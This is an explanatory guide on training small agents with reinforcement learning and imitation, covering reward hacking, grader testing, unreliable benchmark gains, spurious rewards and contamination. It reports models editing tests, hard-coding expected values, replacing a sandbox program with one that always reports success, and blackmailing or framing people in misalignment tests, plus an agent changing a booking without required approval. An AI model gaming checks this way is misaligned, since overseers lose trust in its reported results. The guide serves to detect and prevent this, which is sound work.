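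The example attempts used to warm up a model can also teach it to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turned the number puzzle from Pan's project into a programming task in which the model could edit both the puzzle file and its test file. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through RL alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After the same RL, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated 96% of the time. Some smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated.

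Amateurs often prepare a small model by fine-tuning it on a commercial model's successful attempts and discarding the rest. If the scoring has a flaw, attempts that exploit it can count as successes and stay in the training data. When Khalifa and colleagues removed those attempts before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero, and the model legitimately solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method they tried.

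Task difficulty also affects how quickly a model learns an exploit. Prime Intellect gave a model writing tasks with up to nine rules and a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule to score, which it almost never did, half of its responses contained the word by step 38. With only the easiest rule, which it always satisfied, this took 47 steps. With seven rules and partial credit, which let the model keep improving at the real task, it took 77. The company gives one figure for each setting, so small differences may be chance, but there is a convincing explanation that when honest work can't raise the score any further, training can reinforce only the exploit.

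Telling the model not to cheat doesn't reliably stop it. In Prime Intellect's experiment, an instruction to avoid writing about metals made "silver" spread faster. A strict warning in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment stopped most of the cheating but reduced honest solutions to zero. Penalties for cheating worked better, and in *Countdown-Code* they let honest performance recover. A program could detect every cheat in that experiment by checking whether the model had changed files it was supposed to leave alone.

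*Steering RL Training* suggests that even a poor detector of exploits can help. A model acting as judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught most of the real exploits, and penalising what it flagged gave some protection. It also flagged many honest attempts, so the model being trained learned less about programming.

### Whether cheating spreads

A model that learns to exploit one environment may do the same elsewhere. Khalifa and colleagues trained models with RL on the number puzzle, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. For one model, the share of cheating solutions among those that passed the visible tests had risen from 4% to 41%. During training it had learned to rewrite tests, but on HumanEval it copied expected values into its code. The models seem to have learned to cheat in general, as well as learning a specific way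 to do it.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V3 took improper shortcuts in 0.6% of tests with tools, and that R1-Zero, which comes from the same base model, did so far more often. RL may explain the difference, though V3 had other training that R1-Zero lacked.

Researchers disagree more about whether cheating leads to worse behaviour in general. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and described the available exploits in the prompt. After 24 steps, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also did worse on tests of other misbehaviour, such as blackmailing someone to prevent monitoring or framing a colleague for a financial offence. Models did not change in this way if they were trained in a repaired version of the environment, or if their training prompt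 described the exploits as acceptable.

Other experiments found less misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open-weight models, which reliably learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned. In one of the worst runs, a 32-billion-parameter model framed the colleague in 27% of trials. Another group trained two larger models on a wider range of exploitable programming tasks without describing the exploits. One model learned to replace the sandbox's command-line program with a dummy that always reported success. Both also cheated in new environments, but their misbehaviour rates on the same kind of tests were close to zero, except on one test that one model had sometimes failed before training.

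Small models may be less likely to become broadly misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models trained to imitate insecure code and found that only two, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became consistently misaligned. The training was supervised, so this is only indirect evidence about RL. For an amateur with a 7-billion-parameter model, there is better evidence that the agent might cheat at similar tasks than that it might become broadly misaligned.

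### Checks that catch most of this

The cheapest check comes before training. Like Brown, Corbitt recommends trying the tasks on an existing model first, which also exposes broken tools and missing data. The builder can then test the scoring function like any other piece of software. For the word puzzle, five lines would do:

```python
assert score(correct_groups) == 1           # right answer
assert score(correct_groups[::-1]) == 1     # same groups, other order
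assert score(two_words_swapped) < 1         # nearly right
assert score([all_16_words] * 4) == 0       # every word in every group
assert score([]) == 0                       # no answer
```

The second line checks for false failures, and the fourth would have caught OpenPipe's bug. *Gaia2* tested its grader in much the same way, using correct actions altered by changes known to either preserve or ruin them. For software repair, the builder can delete part of a correct fix and see whether it still passes. *Veritas* (2026) reports that such an incomplete fix earned full marks on 36 of the 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a published benchmark.

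Nobody can list every bad answer in advance, so someone also has to read rollouts during training. If 10% of attempts use an exploit, reading 20 at random gives an 88% chance of seeing at least one that does. If 1% use it, the chance is 18%, so it makes sense to read the highest-scoring attempts too, and to read more after any sudden jump in scores. Reading the model's reasoning often helps, since Thaman found that 72% of exploits came with an explicit written rationale.

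A second grader that isn't used in training can help detect exploits nobody anticipated. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. For programming tasks, an amateur can do the same by holding some tests out of training. The second grader's scores have to stay out of the reward, or the model will learn to exploit that grader too.

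A second grader can miss the same problems as the first. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes training in which scores on a written list of criteria rose while factual correctness and overall quality fell. A stronger judge didn't prevent this, because the criteria left out some of what mattered.

None of these checks requires machine-learning expertise. A programmer who writes good tests already has most of the skill, but also needs to know the subject well enough to recognise a bad answer. Experience doesn't remove the need for these checks, as OpenPipe's engineers found. A coding agent could also look for exploits, but its work needs checking, because frontier agents in *BAITBENCH* (2026) took planted shortcuts in 57.1% of machine-learning runs.

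### Borrowed environments

Environments built by other people can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the scoring code. The models found exploits in 22% of the tasks, and in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A small model that isn't trying to cheat would find fewer exploits, but if it finds even one that works often, training will reinforce that exploit.

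Published tasks also reject correct solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% of them did so. Those tasks were unusually difficult, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

Sharing an environment spreads its faults to everyone who installs it, and the number of shared environments has grown quickly. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) announced that outside contributors had produced more than 400 in two months, partly in return for bounties. Sharing should also spread repairs, but only if someone finds the fault and the maintainer fixes it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* found four tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 that passed wrong solutions, all still unfixed in version 2.1. A beginner still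 benefits from a popular environment because other people have already found some of its faults, but should test it with the same known-good and known-bad attempts as a homemade one.

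## How can a reported gain turn out to be false?

A model can score higher after training without being better at the task. It may have learned to exploit the reward, but false gains also occur when the reward is sound. The test may be so small that the higher score is due to luck, or the builder may have tested the starting model badly, which makes the trained one look better by comparison.

### Luck in small tests

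Many reports of RL gains rely on AIME, the American mathematics competition that DeepSeek used to test R1-Zero. The 2024 version has only 30 questions. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the model's true success rate and n is the number of questions. At a 30% success rate on 30 questions, it is 8.4 points, so the model could easily score 20% or 40%. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 12 points, which makes a rise from 30% to 40% weak evidence of improvement.

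Some of this error comes from the random choice of tokens. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 20 different seeds (the starting values for the random numbers). Scores on AIME 2024 varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds. Running the same model on a different computer cluster changed its average score over several seeds by up to 8 points.

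The researchers recommend at least ten runs for tests this small. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, the standard deviation between runs was 4.8 points, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points. But averaging reduces only the randomness in generating answers. The model might still do better or worse on another 30 questions, and repeated runs on the same questions can't measure that difference.

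Larger tests help, but agents' scores still vary a lot on them. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*) ran coding agents on the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always pick its most likely token, didn't remove the variation. Tiny differences in the engine's arithmetic can still change a token, and runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

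*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Amazon's Rufus-Air team reported a gain of about 2 points on this test from coding-agent RL, so one run of each model is not enough to confirm it.

A builder who tests many checkpoints and reports the best score also tends to overstate the gain, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose training has no effect and the builder tests ten checkpoints once each on AIME. With a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the best score will on average be about 7 points too high. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against the same mistake with repeated runs. The builder can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of tasks and then testing it once on another, as andrewlngdn did with the debugging agent.

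### Gains that shrank on a retest

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested published models with the same software, using the best settings they could find for each. The table shows average scores over ten seeds. The first four rows show the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model and three versions that other teams trained further with RL. The last three show Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and two RL-trained versions of it.

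| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 model, no further RL | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no RL | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% |

Open-RS1 had a reported gain of 10 to 15 points on several tests but showed no significant gain in the retest. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that DeepScaleR was the only RL-trained version of the small R1 model that was robustly better across tests. LIMR gained ten points on the 2024 questions, too much to be due to random token choices, but lost about a point on the 2025 questions.

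RL produced real improvements on larger tests. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Oat-Zero raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4%. But Qwen's makers had already released a version tuned to follow instructions that scored 82.9%, so anyone who wanted a better model could have downloaded that one instead.

### Starting models that looked too weak

A model that can solve a problem may still fail the test because it gives the answer in a format the grader can't read, or because it reaches the token limit before finishing. RL can quickly fix both. The gain is useful, but a better prompt or a higher limit might have achieved the same without training. Temperature can also change an agent's score. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding model repaired 31.4% of the faults at its recommended temperature and only 20.4% at temperature zero.

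In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the pre-training-run scores in seven popular RL papers against official results and the *Sober Look* retests. Most of the papers had substantially understated these scores. In several cases, the trained model scored below the starting model when the starting model was tested properly. They argue that gains presented as better reasoning should at least exceed those from few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

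The comparison used published numbers and didn't retest the trained models, which might also have scored higher under better conditions. It therefore shows that the papers hadn't established their gains, but not how large the real gains were.

### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) got an especially strange result when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with increasingly useless ones. One reward went to any answer in the required format, another only to answers that matched a wrong solution, and a third to answers chosen at random.

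| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, from a start of 49.4% |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Most common answer among the model's own attempts | 27.1 points |
| Chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Useless rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and some got worse. Even Qwen's gains from rewards other than the correct one shrank to between −0.4 and 4.5 points on AIME 2025, which was written after the model's training data ended.

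The starting score explains part of this result. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same untrained model, so the coin-toss model's 70.8% may be only about six points higher. Shao and colleagues added 15 points to the untrained model's score by making its answers begin with "Let's solve this using Python." In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they gained 19.4 points by adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt.

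But training on coin tosses did change the model. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it could not run it. Those answers were right 61% of the time, about twice as often as the others. After training, about 95% of its answers contained code.

A random reward should push each token's probability up as often as down. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains how GRPO's clipping rule, which had helped make the attempts too similar in the *DAPO* run, upsets this balance. A token that is already likely can never reach its upper limit, but it can fall below its lower limit. The rule then blocks further decreases but still allows increases, so likely tokens become more likely regardless of the reward.

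Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias without a language model. In a problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever one the starting policy preferred, while an older method, REINFORCE, didn't. When Shao and colleagues switched off clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, and scores rose or fell by chance. They left the mechanism open in their 2025 paper, but in their February 2026 revision they attribute the gain to this clipping bias and warn that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

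### Questions the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had learned the test questions before any RL training. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also often gave the right answer after seeing only part of the question. It completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems exactly, but none from AIME 2025 or another recent test.

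This is called contamination, and it happens easily because companies train models on huge amounts of web text, which can include published tests with their solutions. Contamination might also help explain why LIMR, which started from this Qwen model, improved on the 2024 questions but not the 2025 ones.

Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, so that no model could have seen the questions before. They trained Qwen on 700 of them and kept 300 for testing. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. The researchers conclude that random rewards mainly help Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

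The arithmetic test can't fully prove this, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways too. Shao and colleagues had also found that Qwen still solved familiar problems when the numbers changed. It couldn't have done that by remembering the answers alone, so it may have memorised methods too.

Later research hasn't settled the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that random rewards activate memorised answers, while *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) explains how such rewards could help without contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards on OLMo-2 and argues that they help when the starting model can already nearly do the task. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, reports gains on some models outside the Qwen family and describes the cause as unresolved.

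An amateur can guard against false gains without knowing which explanation is right. A second training run with rewards decided by coin toss shows how much of the gain would have happened without the real rewards. New questions prevent contamination, which is one advantage of andrewlngdn's invented programming language.

### New ability or better reliability

Even a real gain can mean two different things. The model may have learned to solve tasks it could never solve before, or it may now succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally. Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts at a task succeeds, helps distinguish them. Researchers make n attempts, count the c successes and calculate

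Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) ÷ C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. With two successes in ten attempts, Pass@1 is 20% and Pass@5 is 78%.

Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on a task from 10% to 60%. Pass@1 rises by 50 points, but Pass@64 was already 99.9% and can hardly improve. Researchers had found this pattern in mathematics, where models without RL training caught up with RL-trained ones when both had enough attempts. Many concluded that RL only makes models more reliable at what they could already do.

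Reliability is still valuable, because a user usually wants the agent to succeed the first time. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding model solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. An agent that consistently solved the tasks it now solves occasionally would be much more useful, even if it never solved a new kind of task.

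Agents may also gain new abilities, because they can use what they find in one step to decide the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with LoRA on 200 questions. They gave the trained and untrained agents 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The trained agent solved five questions that the untrained one never did, but failed one that the untrained one had solved.

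Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of ability, but if each of the six changed questions were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five. On 100 problems in mathematics, which was left out of the training, the agent gained three and lost three.

### What multi-turn training improves

A larger study from November 2026, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, gives stronger evidence. It trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on games, programming, tool use and database queries. The trained models outperformed the untrained ones with up to 128 attempts per task. The result also held for two other RL methods, two models from other families and the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench.

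The advantage depended on how many turns the agent could take. The table shows Pass@8 for the 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO.

| Task | A quarter of the usual turns | All the usual turns |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 30.3% → 28.7% | 61.6% → 72.4% |
| Programming with test feedback | 34.0% → 29.2% | 48.3% → 59.0% |
| Tool use | 3.0% → 2.5% | 26.4% → 30.2% |
| Database queries | 23.1% → 23.1% | 33.5% → 46.0% |

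Some of the Frozen Lake and tool-use tasks are impossible in so few turns, but an agent could in principle solve any of the programming or database tasks in one turn. A builder who tests with a generous turn limit and then lowers it to save money could therefore lose the whole gain.

To find out why, the researchers put both models in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of Frozen Lake situations. When the researchers deliberately introduced an error, it chose the better next action in 67.3% of programming situations and 65.7% of Frozen Lake situations. It also completed the task more often than the other model after the error, succeeding 38.5% of the time against 22.9% in programming and 51.3% against 38.6% in Frozen Lake.

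Better recovery from mistakes can greatly improve an agent's success rate on long tasks. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on one step in ten, and any mistake it fails to correct ruins the attempt. If it corrects half its mistakes, it completes 36% of 20-step tasks. If it corrects 80% of them, it completes 67%. On longer tasks, the less reliable agent might not succeed once in 128 attempts, even though it is capable of every step. Whether it appears to lack ability or only reliability therefore depends partly on how many attempts a tester can run.

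Training can also prepare an agent for tighter turn limits. The study's BudgetMix method picks a different turn limit for each group of attempts and tells the model how many turns remain. This raised the programming score from 29.2% to 38.1% when the agent had a quarter of the usual turns, and raised it slightly when the agent had all of them. An amateur who controls the training loop could make this change in a few lines of code.

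### The smallest test that would support a claim

A credible test starts with a fair baseline. The builder should try several prompts on the untrained model, including one with worked examples, and choose its temperature and token limit as carefully as the trained model's. The builder should also test both models on the same machine, with the same tools, turn limit and grader.

The test tasks should come from a different source than the training tasks, but Wang's command-line model was trained and tested on tasks from the same source. If no outside test exists, someone other than the environment's builder could write one.

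A test with more tasks can detect smaller gains. The figures in the table are for one attempt per task and success rates near 50%. In the table, a gain counts as convincing if it is at least twice the standard error of the difference.

| Test tasks | Smallest convincing gain |
|---|---|
| 30 | 26 points |
| 100 | 14 points |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 500 | 6 points |

A builder can usually detect smaller gains by testing both models on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Repeating the evaluation with several seeds reduces the error further, but it measures only one trained model. To show that the method works, the builder also needs to repeat the training with different seeds, because training runs can produce very different results, as Hugging Face's four GeoGuessr runs did.

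Testing a recipe on a second model family, such as Llama alongside Qwen, helps show that the gain doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one model. Anyone recommending the recipe to others should do this, but it's unnecessary for someone who only wants a better agent for their own use.

Evaluation is fairly cheap. Testing two models five times each on 200 tasks takes 2,000 attempts, about as many as Alshehri's Wikipedia agent made in 16 of its roughly 300 training updates. Repeating the training or trying a second model family costs far more, because each requires another full training run.

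## When is copying a stronger agent easier than reinforcement learning?

If an existing agent does the job well, an amateur can copy it instead of using RL. They have the stronger agent, called the teacher, attempt a few thousand tasks, keep the good attempts, and use SFT to train a smaller model, the student, to reproduce them. andrewlngdn's debugging agent was trained this way before RL, but many builders could skip the RL.

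As in RL, a loss mask excludes the tool results from the loss. The sandboxes and the inference engine finish running before training starts, so a sandbox crash loses one example instead of distorting an update. The loss is also a more useful measure of progress than in RL, because it falls as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's next step.

| | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The teacher's, collected once | The model's own, new at every step |
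| Scoring | Useful for discarding bad attempts | Essential, and open to exploitation |
| Running at once | The trainer | Trainer, inference engine and sandboxes |
| Extra skill | Choosing tasks and a teacher | Distributed systems, reading unstable runs |
| Usual failures | Copied faults, no recovery from the student's own mistakes | No signal, collapse, reward hacking |

Both methods still need enough GPU memory for long attempts, and a sound test at the end.

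### SERA's imaginary bugs

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released a coding agent made entirely by imitation in January 2026. As Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, explain, one researcher, two engineers and two advisors did the work, and they considered RL too difficult for a team of that size. Their method makes training examples from any codebase, even one without tests:

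1. The program picks a random function in working code and tells the teacher that it has a bug, choosing from 51 types. Usually there is no such bug, so the teacher improves something else, such as a missing check or unclear documentation.
2. The teacher writes a description of its change, like a request from another programmer.
3. The teacher starts again from the original code with only that description, and tries to make the same change.
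4. The program calculates what share of the first change's lines reappear in the second.

In tests with up to 7,400 examples, students learned as well from attempts with no overlap as from those with a high overlap, which were the only ones the team had expected to keep. The team suggests that even a wrong repair demonstrates useful skills, such as finding the right file and turning an intention into an edit.

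Dettmers, one of the advisors, says that Ethan Shen joined as an intern with no experience of coding agents and was for a time almost the only person on the project. The team first taught searching and editing separately. Five hundred examples made an 8-billion-parameter model almost as good as frontier models at searching code, but editing needed far more. Training on whole attempts turned out to be simpler and nearly as good. The team dropped test-based checking because they couldn't afford the infrastructure. Shen's mentor had co-invented QLoRA and another colleague had built RL systems, so the project doesn't show that a beginner could have developed the recipe alone, though following it is much easier.

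The resulting agent, built on Qwen3-32B, solved 49.5% of the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified with a history limit of 32,000 tokens, and 54.2% with a limit of 64,000. The team estimates that beating earlier fully open agents costs $2,000, or 40 GPU-days, and that RL would cost 26 times as much for equal performance. That ratio is rough because it comes from curves fitted to the team's own results and those of only one RL project, SkyRL.

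Specialising in one codebase was cheaper still, at about $1,300 for 8,000 examples. The team trained a separate student for each of three large Python projects. By their average scores, the three students together solved about 175 of the 350 test repairs from those projects, and the teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, solved about 174. Each student has 32 billion parameters and the teacher has 110 billion, so using a student in place of the teacher saves money on every later use. The students fell behind other models at double the history limit, because they had trained only on shorter attempts.

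### What 100,000 examples bought

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) was a larger academic project that aimed to train an agent for several kinds of work. The team ran more than 100 experiments to find which training examples work best, then trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 of them. The table compares the resulting agent with others built on the same model.

| Agent | Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
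|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B itself | No further training | 29.1% | 7.5% |
| SkyRL-Agent | RL, 4,500 tasks | 39.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSWE | RL, 4,500 tasks | 42.2% | 4.9% |
| Nemotron-Terminal | Imitation, 264,000 examples | 41.9% | 25.1% |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | Imitation, 100,000 examples | 54.0% | 26.2% |

This comparison shows that imitation alone can beat competent RL from the same starting point. It isn't a controlled comparison, because the RL projects used far fewer tasks and concentrated on software repair.

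Choosing the examples took most of the effort. Across 95 sources of tasks, small test models scored from 0.4% to 10.9% on Terminal-Bench. Discarding attempts with fewer than five turns helped, but having a model rewrite the tasks to make them harder did not. The models trained on examples from the strongest teacher, GPT-5.3-Codex, performed worst. One possible reason is that commercial providers often hide a model's full reasoning, which Shen and colleagues consider essential in training data. A beginner would naturally pay for the best model but might get better results from a free one. Each small test used 160 GPU-hours, so an amateur could afford a few but not a hundred.

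Raoof and colleagues also tried RL on an 8-billion-parameter model. Applied directly, RL lowered the model's score on 100 software repairs from 5.3% to 1.0%. After a small amount of imitation training, RL raised the score from 23.7% to 35.7%. That run took about 46 hours on 24 A100s. Across seven benchmarks, the final model averaged 27.9%, practically the same as a model that had imitated 100,000 examples (27.4%).

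But the team had tried eight collections of RL tasks and reported the best. The model averaged 15.1% on the three main tests before RL and 21.7% after training on the best collection, a set of short programming exercises. Six of the other seven collections changed the average by about one point or less, which is smaller than the roughly two-point difference between repeated runs. An amateur who could do only one RL run might easily have picked a collection that produced no measurable improvement.

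### Next to models anyone can download

Neither agent would be a good choice today for general coding. When SERA came out, Devstral Small 2, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, scored 68.0% on SWE-bench Verified, though with a much longer history limit. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in the ThunderSync experiments later reached 74%, counting a repair as solved if any of three attempts worked. Amazon's Rufus-Air, about three times the size of the OpenThoughts agent, scored 42.7% on a slightly newer version of Terminal-Bench. Raoof and colleagues claim the lead only among models that have public training data and are built on Qwen3 or an older model.

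These projects are therefore better evidence that the method works than that the agents are good. Someone who applied it to a newer base model would start from a higher score but have less to gain from a teacher of the same generation.

### What a copy inherits and lacks

Imitation needs a teacher that can do the task, and the student rarely becomes much better than the teacher. Shen and colleagues saw students slightly exceed their teachers, but they think RL may be the only way to make further progress at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists.

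Copying also trains the student only on situations that the teacher got into. A good teacher rarely edits the wrong file, so its attempts contain few examples of recovering from such mistakes. When the student makes one, it is in an unfamiliar situation and more likely to make another. This matters most in long tasks, and multi-turn RL helped most clearly with recovering from mistakes.

A solution with a correct final answer can also contain errors. *從 RLHF 到 RLVR* (tingerwu, 2026), a Chinese-language series on training a small reasoning model, gives the example of a teacher's solution that begins with the wrong value, 3, and ends with the right one, 4. A checker accepts the answer, and SFT teaches the student both numbers. The model solved 103 of 640 problems before SFT and 66 after the best of the three forms of SFT that tingerwu tried. That drop is too large to be chance. SERA's tolerance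 of faulty examples may not extend to mathematics, where one wrong line can ruin the rest of a solution.

Students can pick up habits that the builder tried to filter out. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) investigated why a version of Google's Gemini trained only with SFT got confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts from the training data did not. An amateur who dislikes something about a teacher should probably change teachers instead of relying on a filter.

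### A grade for every token

On-policy distillation reduces the problem of unfamiliar situations by letting the student make its own attempts, as in RL, and having the teacher grade each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares RL to playing chess and learning only who won, and SFT to watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will never reach. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach grade every move in the novice's own games.

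The teacher doesn't write anything. It reads the student's attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token at that point. The grade is

grade = ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the grade is −2.3 when the teacher gives it 0.05 and +0.18 when the teacher gives it 0.6. The training program uses these grades in place of GRPO's advantages, so on Tinker the change to an RL script can be a single line. The average grade over many attempts is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's behaviour is from the teacher's. Training moves this average towards zero.

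A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit of information for a whole attempt, while a teacher grades every token, so an attempt of 5,000 tokens gets 5,000 grades. In the company's example, a small model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher sharply penalizes the words that begin the wrong line of thought. The wrong answer at the end gets almost no penalty, because it follows predictably from what came before. Training can also use unfinished attempts, since no grade depends on the outcome.

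Copying a stronger model can take much less compute than RL. Qwen's developers started from a model that scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 competition. RL raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The tenfold difference in compute is convincing, though the scores differ by only about two of the competition's 30 questions.

Amateurs can use the complete scripts that Tang (2025) published in *On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning with SkyRL*, and Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* covers very large teachers. The teacher usually has to be an open-weight model, because the method needs its probability for every token the student wrote, which commercial services generally don't provide. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the student and teacher must also have compatible ways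 of thinking, and the teacher must know something that the student's training hasn't covered. A higher benchmark score isn't enough. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and it isn't yet known whether the teacher's grades stay useful over an agent's hundreds of turns.

### Why room for improvement isn't enough

After SFT, a builder has to decide whether to add RL. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* (August 2026) found that headroom, the distance the score could still rise, was not enough by itself for RL to help. The study applied GRPO after SFT to structured generation, which means producing output in a required format. It used data from ABO, a public collection of Amazon product listings, and controlled for difficulty.

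Silent groups are one explanation, since the model learns nothing from a task it always fails, even though that task leaves the most room for improvement. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Most of the improvement came from questions the model could already solve sometimes. Questions it had failed in all 32 attempts before training mostly stayed unsolved.

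*Designing RNAs with Language Models* (2026) tested the remedy on RNA design, which is not an agent task. RL on every design target made many results worse. A second run used only about 2,800 targets, on which the model had some success and its attempts varied. It improved results on most of those targets and many of the excluded ones, and training took 16 hours instead of 47.

Examples can help an agent learn tasks that RL can't teach it, even when there is no stronger agent to copy. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes a database agent that failed some questions in all 16 attempts. Its developers gave a model the correct query for each of these questions, so it didn't have to find the answer itself, and asked it to write out the reasoning that leads to that query. They used the results for SFT before starting RL.

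RL can still improve a current model when its conditions are met. In *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B on simulated office and customer-service work, with rewards based on checking the records the agent left behind. In 15 of 20 attempts before training, the agent changed a hotel booking without the manager's approval that company policy required. After 50 steps of RL on other tasks, it never did. The number of tasks it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107 out of 507. Passing every attempt is demanding, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes 20 in a row only 12% of the time. The team doesn't report how well imitation would have done.

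### Which goals need RL

For general coding or command-line work, an amateur probably needs neither imitation nor reinforcement learning, because downloading a newer model gives a better agent. An amateur who wants a cheaper or private version of something an existing agent does well should try imitation first. AI coding assistants also tend to choose imitation when they train models themselves.

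RL is necessary when the goal is to beat every available teacher. OpenPipe's email agent outscored the best commercial model in its comparison, which would have been unlikely if it had been trained to copy that model. RL is also the better choice when no agent does the task reliably, but a program can check success and the starting model sometimes succeeds. It is also better when the agent can do the task but does so inconsistently.

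Imitation can be easier than RL and still produce a worse agent. In andrewlngdn's project, RL alone beat imitation alone on all three groups of bugs, even though the teacher was very good. The project suited RL unusually well because it had at most eight turns, the interpreter was fast, and the model could already fix half of the simple bugs.

Before renting a GPU for training, a builder can run the best available agent and the untrained model on 50 tasks, several times each. The results show whether the agent is worth copying and whether RL would have any successes to learn from.

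## Can an AI coding assistant replace the missing expertise?

An amateur who lacks some of these skills can give the work to a coding assistant. Programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI let a language model write scripts, run commands on the user's machine and read the results, so an assistant could in principle carry out a whole training project. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving an assistant a GPU, letting it work without human help, and measuring how well the model it trains performs.

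### Ten hours with one GPU

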